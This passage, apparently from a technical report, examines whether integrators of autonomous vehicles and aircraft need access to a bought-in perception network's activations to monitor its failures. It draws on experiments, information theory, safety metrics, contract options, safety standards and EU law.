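The ensemble was also faster. Five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop processor, and SelfOracle took 12.8. ThirdEye took 105 times as long as an ensemble because it has to compute a new attention map for each image.

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports a similar early result in favour of access. A network predicted another network's steering errors better from maps of the pixels that influenced the steering than from the camera images.

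Neither SelfOracle nor this image-based predictor used the steering angles or the car's speed, which an integrator would normally have. The comparisons show that internals can be more useful than images alone, but they do not test whether internals are more useful than all the data available to an integrator.

### Adding activations to a strong baseline

In September 2026, Advani and colleagues tested whether monitoring gets worse without access to a model's internals, using two public driving models. LaneSegNet uses images from seven cameras to draw a map of the surrounding lanes. VAD plans the car's path for the next three seconds as six positions, half a second apart. For each model, the team trained one monitor on activations, one on information available outside the model, and one on both.

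Comparing a monitor of the outputs with a monitor of the activations doesn't show whether adding the activations would catch more errors. Suppose the camera unit misses 100 pedestrians. The output monitor catches 80 of the misses and the activation monitor catches 70. If all 70 are among the 80, the activations add nothing. If 15 of the 70 are among the 20 that the output monitor did not catch, a combined monitor could catch 95. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so the integrator has to add the activations to the output monitor and measure the change.

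For LaneSegNet, Advani and colleagues matched each predicted lane with a real one and measured the average distance between their lines. They counted a frame as a failure if this distance was above 0.5 metres. The output monitor used 167 numbers calculated from the predicted lanes, such as their confidence, length, curvature and smoothness. The activation monitor used 576 numbers that summarised the model's activations from the camera images and from its internal top-down view of the road.

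For VAD, the outside information was only 24 numbers: the planned positions, the car's own motion and the driving command, such as "turn left". The activation monitor used the 512 numbers from which VAD plans its path. The table gives the AUROC of each monitor for several definitions of failure.

| Model and failure | Activations | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lane error above 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
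| VAD: on average over 2 m from the human driver's path | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: over 1 m to one side of that path after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: final direction differs by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: plan comes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not given |
| VAD: plan touches a road boundary that the human driver avoided | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding activations never produced a statistically clear improvement. For LaneSegNet, the AUROC fell by 0.0135 (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.008). Over five repetitions with different random starting points, it rose by 0.006 (interval −0.016 to 0.027). These results rule out a large benefit from these activations with this kind of monitor, but a small one is still possible.

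A monitor with more information can do worse because it has to learn which of its inputs are useful. VAD's combined monitor had 536 inputs instead of 24, and with limited examples it could learn to predict failures from chance patterns in the extra inputs. Advani and colleagues therefore also trained the two LaneSegNet monitors separately and combined only their final scores. When a vehicle discarded the riskiest 20% of frames, 32.86% of the remaining frames were failures with the output monitor alone and 32.78% with the combined score.

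The result depended on giving the outside monitor everything available. When either a path error above 2 metres or a collision counted as a failure, a monitor using VAD's activations had an AUROC of 0.844. An outside monitor reached 0.815 using the planned path and the command, and 0.753 using the car's motion and the command. With only one of these as the baseline, access to the activations would have seemed to help. The outside monitor reached 0.900 when it used the path, the motion and the command together.

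### Circular endpoints and other limits

An endpoint is what a monitor has to predict. For VAD, the main endpoint is the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path. The outside monitor receives the planned path, which is one of the two paths compared to define a failure. It might predict failures well just by learning that certain plans, such as fast turns, tend to differ from what people do.

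Advani and colleagues therefore added the last two endpoints in the table, which depend on the positions of other road users and the edges of the road. The outside monitor receives neither, but VAD's activations, which are computed from camera images, could contain both. Access to the activations still gave no clear advantage. For road users, however, all the monitors were weak, with an AUROC of about 0.70, so their similar scores may mean only that none of them extracted the useful information.

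The high scores for direction are also misleading, because the monitors had mostly learned to recognise turns. Plans often have the wrong direction in turns but rarely on straight roads, and the driving command alone reached an AUROC of 0.795. On strongly curved paths, every monitor was close to chance.

Advani and colleagues tested only two models, too few to settle the question for every perception system. Their monitors were small networks that received heavily condensed activations, and larger monitors with access to complete layers might detect more. They also tested VAD on recorded drives, so its plans did not affect the later camera images, whereas in a moving vehicle they would.

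The most important limit for the delivery vehicle is that the LaneSegNet endpoint measures only how accurately the model drew the lanes it found, and excludes missed and invented lanes. A badly drawn lane may have an odd width or an uneven edge, which an output monitor can examine. But if the camera unit misses a pedestrian, the list may contain no trace of the person.

Some evidence suggests that activations help more with missed objects. For example, the monitor Zimmermann and colleagues built for YOLOv8 did much better than one that used only DINO's image features. But the DINO monitor did not receive YOLOv8's list of detections, so this comparison has the same weakness as those with SelfOracle. A better test for the camera unit would be to add activations to a monitor that already has the image, the full list of detections, earlier frames and a second sensor.

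### Could an integrator build the output monitor?

Advani and colleagues fitted all their monitors, including those that did not use activations, on the training portions of the two public data sets. LaneSegNet and VAD were presumably trained on the same frames, though they do not confirm this. An integrator normally lacks the data a bought-in model was trained on, so the experiment does not directly show what an integrator can achieve.

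However, the output monitors do not need those frames. An integrator can instead label the component's outputs on its own recordings. For a planner such as VAD, the integrator can let a person drive while the planner only makes suggestions, then compare each suggestion with what the driver did over the next three seconds. For LaneSegNet, the integrator would need an accurate map of the lanes, which costs more.

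Its own recordings might even give better results, because a model's errors on its training images are less typical. If the audit's monitors learned from such errors, this may have weakened the activation monitors and the output monitors to different degrees. Repeating the audit with frames that neither model had seen would show whether the ranking changes.

The integrator also needs outputs as detailed as LaneSegNet's, because the output monitor used the shapes and confidence scores of many lanes. The camera unit's list contains much less, so the integrator might gain more from asking for low-scoring candidates than for activations.

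### What information theory implies

A component computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain information about the scene that was not in the input. In information theory, this is called the data processing inequality. Let X be the complete input, A the activations, and Y whether the component fails on this input. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero if X does not help predict failures.

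If the component is deterministic, X fixes A, so adding A to X provides nothing new:

I(Y; X, A) = I(Y; X).

The information in the pair is also the information in A plus whatever X adds to it:

I(Y; X, A) = I(Y; A) + I(Y; X | A).

The last term cannot be negative, so I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; X). The same reasoning applies to outputs O that the component computes from a complete layer of activations, which gives

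I(Y; O) ≤ I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; X).

In principle, the image is therefore at least as informative as the activations, which are at least as informative as the outputs. Advani and colleagues found that output monitors did better than activation monitors. This is consistent with the ordering, which describes the information available to an ideal monitor, because a real monitor has limited data and computing power. The activation monitors in the audit also received condensed activations instead of a complete layer, and VAD's outside monitor received the car's motion and the command directly.

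A small example shows how access can still help. Suppose a neuron with weights 0.5 and −1 is decisive, and the network fails when its sum, 0.5x₁ − x₂, is within 0.1 of zero:

| Inputs x₁ and x₂ | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 1 | Correct |
| 2 and 2 | −1 | Correct |
| 2 and 1 | 0 | Failure |
| 4 and 2 | 0 | Failure |

A monitor that reads the sum needs only a threshold, which engineers can set from a few labelled failures. A monitor that reads the inputs has the same information but must first learn that x₂ is dangerous when it is about half of x₁. This is easy with two inputs, but each of the camera unit's images has about 6.2 million values, and the relation between pixels and failures is far more complicated.

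The number of examples needed to fit a simple weighted sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. At ten examples per input, a monitor that reads 512 activations needs about 5,000 examples, while one that reads every pixel needs 62 million. Embeddings from public foundation models reduce this difference, but they describe the scene in general and may omit the details that cause this network to fail. In practice, activations may encode the input better, which would reduce the number of labelled failures the integrator needs.

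The inequality also assumes that the monitor's designer knows how inputs relate to failures, but an integrator does not know the function that the component computes. If one detector finds the pedestrian in an image and another misses it, an observer who knows neither detector cannot tell from the image alone which one failed. When the function is uncertain, activations can provide information about it that the image lacks. ThirdEye's advantage with faulty steering networks fits this explanation, because a monitor that has never observed a particular network cannot infer from an ordinary sunny image that the network is badly trained.

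An integrator can learn from outside about the function a component computes by recording where the component fails, but it has to start again after each update. The integrator may also lack the component's complete input. For example, dirt on the component's lens may show up in its activations but will not show up in images from a second camera. If the component has memory, its complete input also includes earlier frames. A hardware fault can also produce activations that do not follow from the input.

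### Safety gained and availability lost

AUROC shows how well a monitor ranks frames, but not how much safer it makes a vehicle or how often it interrupts a journey. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. In their simplest form, each is a share of all images:

- Safety gain is the share on which the component is wrong and the monitor rejects its output.
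- Residual hazard is the share on which the component is wrong and the monitor accepts its output.
- Availability cost is the share on which the component is right but the monitor rejects its output.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the component's error rate, and safety gain divided by that error rate is the monitor's recall.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (April 2026) uses these measures to compare monitors for a network that locates the runway during aircraft landing. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways. The table compares three monitors. Its last column, the share of alarms that were correct, can be calculated from the other two columns.

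| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Brightness and three other image properties | 4.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Boxes around the network's last-layer values | 4.0% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20% of the time. The two monitors that did not need internals were therefore hardly better than chance at finding the network's errors, while the box monitor achieved a similar safety gain with less than half the loss of availability. This is the clearest result in favour of access for an aircraft component. But the monitors without internals were very simple, and neither checked the network's reported boxes or confidence, so the comparison does not show whether a strong output monitor would have matched the box monitor.

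The ranking changed on artificially damaged images. With the mildest random noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of images. The monitor of image properties caught all the errors, but it rejected 99.8% of the images, so the landing system would have been almost unusable. The box monitor rejected 15.3% of the images and caught only 12% of the errors. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images and the box monitor caught under 6% of the errors. A likely reason is that the box monitor checks only the runways the network reports, and heavy noise probably made the network miss the runway altogether.

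Guerin and colleagues obtained the opposite result in a small test with a network that classifies photographs. They fitted the same type of monitor to the network's own activations and to the activations of a separate autoencoder, then changed the brightness of the test images. The network was wrong on about 32% of them:

| Source of the monitor's information | Errors caught | Availability cost | Correct alarms |
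|---|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoder | 57% | 30.4% | 38% |
| The network's own activations | 23% | 15.4% | 32% |

The monitor with access did no better than random rejection. Neither test settles whether missing access makes monitoring worse in general, because the layer, the type of monitor and the test images all differ.

The three measures can also take account of what happens after an alarm. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians, with twelve kinds of image fault. Its monitor checked image contrast and whether reported boxes appeared too suddenly, neither of which requires access to internals. The monitor looked good when judged by detection errors, catching about three-quarters of them at an availability cost of 6.5%. But it prevented only half of the accidents and made the car unavailable for 80% of its running time. The car was unavailable for so long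 partly because it stopped at the first alarm and did not start again.

A needless alarm can also reduce safety. In another of their tests, a drone looks for a place to make an emergency landing. If the monitor rejects a safe site and no other is available, the drone stops its motors and descends by parachute wherever it is. A slightly higher AUROC might not prevent any more accidents, so an integrator deciding whether to pay for access to activations should compare monitors with and without them in simulations of the whole vehicle, with both monitors set to reduce availability by the same amount.

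### What access gives besides alarms

Engineers can also use a component's internals to examine it before deployment or after an incident. Casper and colleagues argue that testing a system only through its inputs and outputs is not enough for a rigorous audit. With access to weights, activations and gradients, auditors can search for failures more effectively, study how the system reaches its answers and retrain a copy to see how its behaviour changes. Documentation and training data also help them choose what to test.

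Auditors can spend days looking for the worst possible input and can alter a copy of the network, while a runtime monitor has a few milliseconds to check the current frame. Casper and colleagues' argument about audits therefore does not show that runtime monitoring requires access to internals, nor do the runtime monitoring results from LaneSegNet and VAD show that audits can be done without it.

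Engineers can use access to diagnose errors. Suppose the camera unit misses a pedestrian. Engineers with access could train a small network to recognise pedestrians from an intermediate layer and apply it to that frame. If it detects the pedestrian, the information was probably lost in later layers or in the unit's confidence filter, and a lower threshold might help. If not, the supplier may need more training images of similar scenes. Without access, engineers can vary the scene and see what changes, as Fremont and colleagues did when they switched off shadows for Boeing's taxiing network. This can identify the conditions that cause an error, but not where in the network it arises.

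Access also makes it easier to test for hidden defects. A network might ignore any pedestrian who wears a certain printed pattern, either by accident or because someone tampered with the training images. Ordinary test drives would rarely include that pattern. An engineer with gradients can search for it by starting from a random patch, computing how each pixel affects the pedestrian's score, and changing the patch to lower it. A colour patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values. One gradient calculation covers them all, but without gradients the simplest method needs a separate run for each value. At 20 milliseconds per run, each change to the patch takes 150 seconds, so 100 changes take about four hours, compared with a few seconds for all 100 with gradients.

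Four hours for one patch is practical in an audit, so a determined integrator could do some of this work without access to the network's internals, provided the network accepts test images. Testing thousands of patches, positions and lighting conditions would take far too long. More efficient search methods would reduce the extra time needed without access, but they can miss patterns that gradients would reveal.

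After an update, an integrator without access can run the old and new versions on the same recordings and compare their lists. If 10,000 independent frames show no differences, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.03% of similar frames would show one. At ten frames a second, that still allows a changed list about every five and a half minutes. Engineers with access can also check whether activations have moved closer to a point where the output would change, and so find weaknesses that have not yet caused an error. This works best when the supplier has only adjusted the existing network, because the individual neurons of a network trained from scratch don't correspond to those of the old one, which makes the activations much harder to compare.

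## Ways to obtain more access

A camera unit can technically send out more than an object list, so the integrator's access depends largely on what it can negotiate with the supplier. The supplier gives up least if it builds the monitor itself and sends out only the monitor's output, and most if it sells the model's weights. Standards and laws affect the negotiation, because an integrator can more easily insist on information it needs to get its vehicle approved.

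### A health signal from the supplier

The supplier could train an error predictor like *TRIM* on the camera unit's activations, run it inside the unit and add a health score between 0 and 1 to each list. It could also build in Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble. A score of one byte per frame adds only 10 bytes a second. The supplier would not have to reveal its weights or training images, but it would have to maintain the monitor and pay for extra computing power in every unit.

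The contract has to define what a low score means. For the delivery vehicle, it could require the score to fall below an agreed value within two frames whenever the list omits a pedestrian who is in the vehicle's path and less than 40 metres away. The integrator should ask for the score itself, not just an alarm. Every alarm makes the unit look unreliable, so a supplier that chooses the threshold has a reason to keep alarms rare.

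The integrator also has to notice if the monitor stops working. The network and the monitor probably share a chip, and if the chip freezes, the unit might keep sending its last score. If the unit also sends a counter that rises by one with each frame, the integrator can treat a stopped counter as an alarm.

### Testing the health signal

The integrator can test the signal from outside, using drives that the supplier has never seen:

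1. Record the camera unit's lists and health scores, along with images and laser scans from separate sensors.
2. Have people mark the pedestrians, and find those whom the list omits.
3. Count successive frames in which the unit misses the same person as one failure, because they are not independent.
4. Count the failures during which the score stayed high. These are the signal's misses.
5. Count how often the score was low although the list was right. These are its false alarms.

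If the signal misses a share p of all failures, the chance that it misses none of n independent failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With no misses in 300 failures, the miss rate is therefore below about 1%. If the signal misses some failures, the integrator needs more of them to show the same bound:

| Misses observed | Failures needed to show a miss rate below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
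|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

If the unit fails on 1 frame in 1,000 and each failure lasts ten frames, the vehicle records 3.6 separate failures an hour, and collecting 299 of them takes about 83 hours of driving.

A realistic signal will miss some failures unless its threshold is so cautious that it raises constant false alarms. With invented figures for 300 failures, the choice might look like this:

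| Alarm when the score is below | Failures missed | Upper bound on miss rate | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60 | 24.2% | 4 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 7.6% | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.0% | 900 |

The last row has the best bound, but the vehicle would get a false alarm every four seconds. The integrator should choose the threshold on one set of drives and calculate the bound on another, since a threshold that happens to suit one set will look better there than it really is.

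The integrator can collect failures faster by causing them. It can place a dummy pedestrian in front of the vehicle and spray mud on the lens, shine a lamp into it or cover it with a dark filter. For faults inside the unit, such as a corrupted weight in memory, it needs a test mode from the supplier. Each result applies only to the kind of fault tested. If the signal catches all of 300 failures with a muddy lens, its miss rate for such failures is below about 1%. But if mud causes 30% of failures on the road and the integrator has not tested the other 70%, the overall miss rate could still be as high as

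0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 100% = 70.3%.

The way the integrator finds natural failures can also bias the result. If people check only frames where the laser scanner and the camera unit disagree, they will overlook pedestrians that both missed. The health signal may fail in these cases too, so people should also check a random sample of frames in full.

Even an accurate signal may add nothing to what the integrator already has, so the integrator should also test it together with its own monitor, as Advani and colleagues did with activations.

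### Activations, training data and weights

If the supplier exports activations, the integrator can build its own box, distance or error-prediction monitor and fit it to the roads where its vehicles drive. The supplier has to document which layer the numbers come from and provide the bandwidth. It may also reveal more than it intends. In a classifier that ends with softmax, the activations a before the last layer and the probabilities of any two classes i and j satisfy

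ln(p_i / p_j) = (w_i − w_j) · a + (b_i − b_j),

where w and b are the last layer's weights and constants. With 512 activations, the equation has 513 unknowns for each pair of classes. An integrator that receives the activations and all class probabilities for 513 sufficiently different objects can solve for these unknowns, and so learns the differences between the classes' weights.

The integrator can use the same equation to check the export. If the equation holds for later objects, apart from rounding, the activations almost certainly come from the network that produced the probabilities. A supplier that wants to reveal less can export only averages from earlier layers, or use a secret matrix to reduce the 512 numbers to 64. The integrator can still fit a distance monitor to the 64 numbers, though the reduction loses some information.

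For data-box monitors, the supplier can share the distribution of its training images' embeddings, along with a table of how many images show night, rain or snow and how many come from each country. The supplier only has to compute them. The integrator cannot verify these summaries without seeing the images, but an independent assessor with access to the images can. If the supplier reports that 10% of its images show night scenes, the assessor can check this to within about 3 percentage points using a random sample of 400 images.

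An integrator that buys the weights can use any white-box monitor that doesn't require retraining. For monitors that do, it also needs the training data and permission to retrain. The integrator can verify the purchase by running the weights on recorded frames and comparing the results with the unit's lists. The price is likely to be high, since the supplier risks losing later sales. An open model provides similar access, but the integrator must then produce safety evidence that it would otherwise expect from a supplier.

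Escrow is a compromise in which a third party holds the weights and training settings and releases them if the supplier goes out of business or abandons the product. This protects the integrator from being left with a network that nobody can repair, but it does not make a new monitor possible before the release. The integrator can ask the third party to confirm that the deposited files reproduce the unit's outputs.

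### Assessors and confidential computing

An independent assessor can inspect the weights and data under a confidentiality agreement and report only its conclusions. The assessor can check how the supplier built its health signal and use gradients to search for hidden defects, but the integrator gains no new monitor. The supplier has to pay for staff time and perhaps the assessor's fee, but one inspection can serve many customers.

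The integrator should find out who paid the assessor, what the assessor could examine and which version of the network it tested. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if any weight changes, can link the report to that version. The integrator can compare the hash in the report with the one its camera unit sends, but a unit that is faulty or designed to deceive could send the wrong hash.

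Confidential computing addresses that problem with a processor that protects part of its memory from everyone, including its owner. The processor can also sign a statement of which program it has loaded there, which engineers call remote attestation. An integrator and a supplier could use it as follows:

1. The integrator writes a white-box monitor, and the supplier reviews the code.
2. The processor loads the monitor into protected memory and signs its hash.
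3. The supplier checks the signature and sends a key that unlocks the weights inside that memory.
4. The integrator supplies camera frames, and the monitor computes whatever activations and gradients it needs.
5. Only the monitor's score leaves the protected memory.

The integrator could in principle run almost any white-box monitor this way without seeing the weights. It can use the signed hashes to verify that the agreed monitor and network are running. The supplier has to support suitable hardware. It also has to review the code carefully, because a monitor could be written to leak the weights through its scores. At one byte per frame and ten frames a second, leaking 10 million one-byte weights would take about 12 days of driving.

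Both companies also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken several protections of this kind. The method may be easier to use in a data centre than in a vehicle. The integrator could fit a monitor to its own recordings in the data centre, and the supplier could then install the monitor in the camera unit.

### What the safety standards require

Car safety standards already assume that companies buy parts from one another. They require the companies to divide up the safety work and exchange the results, but they leave the details to the contract.

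| Standard | Edition | What it contributes for a bought component |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Agreement on who does which safety work, for hazards caused by malfunctions |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Analysis of conditions in which a system without faults is still unsafe |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | Safety requirements, data and evidence for AI in road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | A structured safety argument for an autonomous product, including its bought parts |

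ISO 26262 requires a development interface agreement when a carmaker and a supplier share development. The agreement states which company performs each safety activity, which documents they exchange and how they report problems. The integrator can use the agreement to specify the health signal, activations or failure reports it needs, but the standard does not entitle the integrator to any of these.

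A supplier that develops a camera unit for many customers may treat it as a safety element out of context. It designs the unit without knowing the final vehicle and writes down its assumptions. For example, it might assume that the camera is mounted 1.4 metres above the road, that the vehicle drives no faster than 60 km/h, and that another sensor confirms every obstacle. The integrator must check each assumption. If the camera on a delivery vehicle is only 0.9 metres above the road, the two companies have to analyse the difference or move the camera.

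Such assumptions can also shift responsibility to the buyer. A supplier might assume that the integrator detects missed pedestrians independently, without providing the raw frames or health signal that would help. An integrator that accepts this assumption is responsible for the monitoring and should plan for a second sensor.

ISO 21448 applies more directly to the typical failure of a perception model. The integrator has to identify conditions, such as low sun, in which the unit misses pedestrians without being faulty, and the supplier probably knows many of them from its own tests. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI components, including how to manage training data and how to monitor the system in use. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

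UL 4600 requires the developer of an autonomous product to support its safety claims with evidence and have them independently assessed. It also calls for measurements during operation to check whether the claims still hold. For the camera unit, one such measurement could be the number of missed pedestrians that the health signal did not flag. None of the four standards prescribes a white-box monitor, and an integrator could satisfy them with black-box monitors if its evidence is good enough.

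### Assurance for aviation

Aircraft makers have a stronger reason to demand information, because a certifying authority may refuse a component without it. In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA says the evidence for an AI system includes verification, robustness tests, performance monitoring, configuration control, and controls on how developers collect, select and label data. An aircraft maker cannot produce evidence about data labelling for a sealed network, so the supplier has to provide it, either to the aircraft maker or perhaps directly to the authority.

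The rules are not yet final. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet responded to those comments in September 2026, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a third issue of its technical guidance, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and more highly automated systems.

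Industry is writing its own standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented that month gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* listed 31 December 2026. A buyer that writes the standard into a contract should name the exact draft or edition and agree on what happens if a later one differs.

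### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act is the closest thing to a legal right of access. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and the supplier of a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. When the system is a safety component built into a product, the provider is normally the product's manufacturer. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report, notes that real supply chains are often more complicated than the roles in the Act. The camera unit's supplier may have bought the network, in which case it needs a similar agreement with the company that trained it.

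The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, strengthened this duty by adding AI models to the supplies that Article 25(4) covers and making breaches punishable by fines. The maximum fine under the Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. Suppliers that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

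How much a supplier must disclose is unclear. Article 25(4) does not mention activations or weights and covers only what is necessary for compliance. A supplier could cite Advani and colleagues' results to argue that a monitor does not need activations. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets, but in the consolidated text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page it refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3. That does not mean paragraph 4 overrides trade secrets. Under a recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suppliers are expected to help "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets". Recitals guide how courts read a law but do not create duties.

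Article 25(4) does not apply to most of these products. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections, and Article 2(2) excludes high-risk systems in products covered by Section B from most of the Act, including Article 25. Section B includes the laws on cars and civil aviation. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, with effect from 27 July 2026.

| Product with a high-risk AI component | Section | Does Article 25(4) apply? | Requirements for the product |
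|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot, as a medical device | A | Yes, from 2 August 2028 | The AI Act and medical device law |
| Car or road-going delivery vehicle | B | No | Vehicle rules, which must take account of the Act's technical requirements |
| Aircraft | B | No | Aviation rules, which must do the same |
| Warehouse robot, as machinery | B | No | New machinery rules that reflect those requirements, due by 2 August 2028 |

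Even for Section A products, the Commission can limit Article 25 where other product law gives equal protection.

The technical requirements that carry over are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act and include data quality, documentation, accuracy and robustness. For machinery, the new rules must also reflect the Act's provisions on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Neither set of provisions includes Article 25, which is in Section 3. The makers of cars, aircraft and machines may therefore have to document a bought network without a matching right to demand the information, in which case they would need to secure it by contract.

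The new Article 25(2) in the Omnibus has useful wording for such a contract. It applies when a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, for instance by putting it to a new use. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". An integrator outside the scope of the Act can ask for the same three items. The EU's AI Office may also publish voluntary contract terms free of charge.

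### Liability and UN regulations

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and if a defective component makes the whole product defective, the manufacturers of both are liable. A pedestrian injured by the delivery vehicle could therefore claim from both the integrator and the camera unit's supplier. The supplier can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the vehicle's design or the integrator's instructions.

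A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets, if a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Only people seeking compensation have this right, so an integrator cannot use it to obtain activations for a monitor. But an integrator that may have to explain the camera unit's behaviour in court has good reason to require the supplier to keep test records and help with investigations.

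UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a carmaker to have suitable arrangements with its suppliers, such as contracts and clear interfaces, so that their safety management meets the regulation's requirements. The carmaker must also document the system for the approval authority. Both duties help the carmaker obtain information about how a supplier develops and tests its network, but neither requires the supplier to export the network's internal values.

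### When the supplier updates the network

A new version of the network can make a monitor useless. Suppose the old network gave normal pedestrians a first activation between 0.2 and 0.4, and the new one gives them values between 0.6 and 0.9. A box monitor fitted to the old range will raise an alarm for every normal pedestrian, which the integrator will notice at once. Missed alarms are harder to notice. They occur if the new network produces values between 0.2 and 0.4 when it misclassifies a person.

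A health signal avoids the refitting, because the supplier can update the monitor and the network together, but the integrator still has to measure the monitor's miss rate again. The integrator can reuse only the old failures that the new network repeats. If the new network detects 200 of the 300 pedestrians whom the old one missed, 100 failures remain usable. If it fails half as often, collecting 299 new failures takes about 166 hours of driving instead of 83.

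UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to manage software updates and assess whether an update affects an approved system. A carmaker can do this only if its suppliers announce what they change. For the camera unit, the contract could include these terms:

- Every object list carries the version numbers of the network and the health monitor.
- The supplier gives 90 days' notice of an update and describes the changes, including changes to the training data.
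- The integrator can run both versions on its recordings, or have the supplier do so and return the lists.
- The supplier repeats an agreed set of tests and reports any result that got worse.
- The integrator can keep the old version until its own tests are complete.

An urgent security or safety fix may need to be installed in less than 90 days. The contract can allow this but require the vehicle to drive more slowly, or only in easier conditions, until the integrator has retested the monitor.

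### Suppliers' objections

A supplier may object that a health signal creates a permanent record of its product's weaknesses, but withholding the signal gives it limited protection. The integrator already records the object lists and can find many of the errors by comparing them with another sensor's output. Under the new liability rules, a court could also order the supplier to disclose its own test results. A working signal could also prevent some of the accidents that lead to claims.

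Suppliers may also fear blame for needless stops. If the integrator chooses the threshold, the contract can make the integrator responsible for false alarms up to the rate both companies measured before delivery. The supplier is then responsible only if the signal performs worse than agreed.

A supplier with twenty customers cannot maintain a different set of activations for each. It could offer every customer the same health score and fixed set of activation summaries, and charge extra for anything else. A small integrator would probably have to accept this standard package, since it has little influence over a supplier that sells millions of units. If the package is inadequate, the integrator can choose another supplier or add sensors.

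Finally, a supplier can point out that researchers have not shown that activations improve a good black-box monitor. The two companies can test this on their own product. The supplier runs the network on the integrator's labelled recordings and returns the activations for those frames only. The integrator then adds them to its existing monitor and counts how many more of the network's missed pedestrians the monitor catches at the same false-alarm rate. If it catches no more, the integrator can spend its money on raw frames, low-scoring boxes or a second sensor instead.
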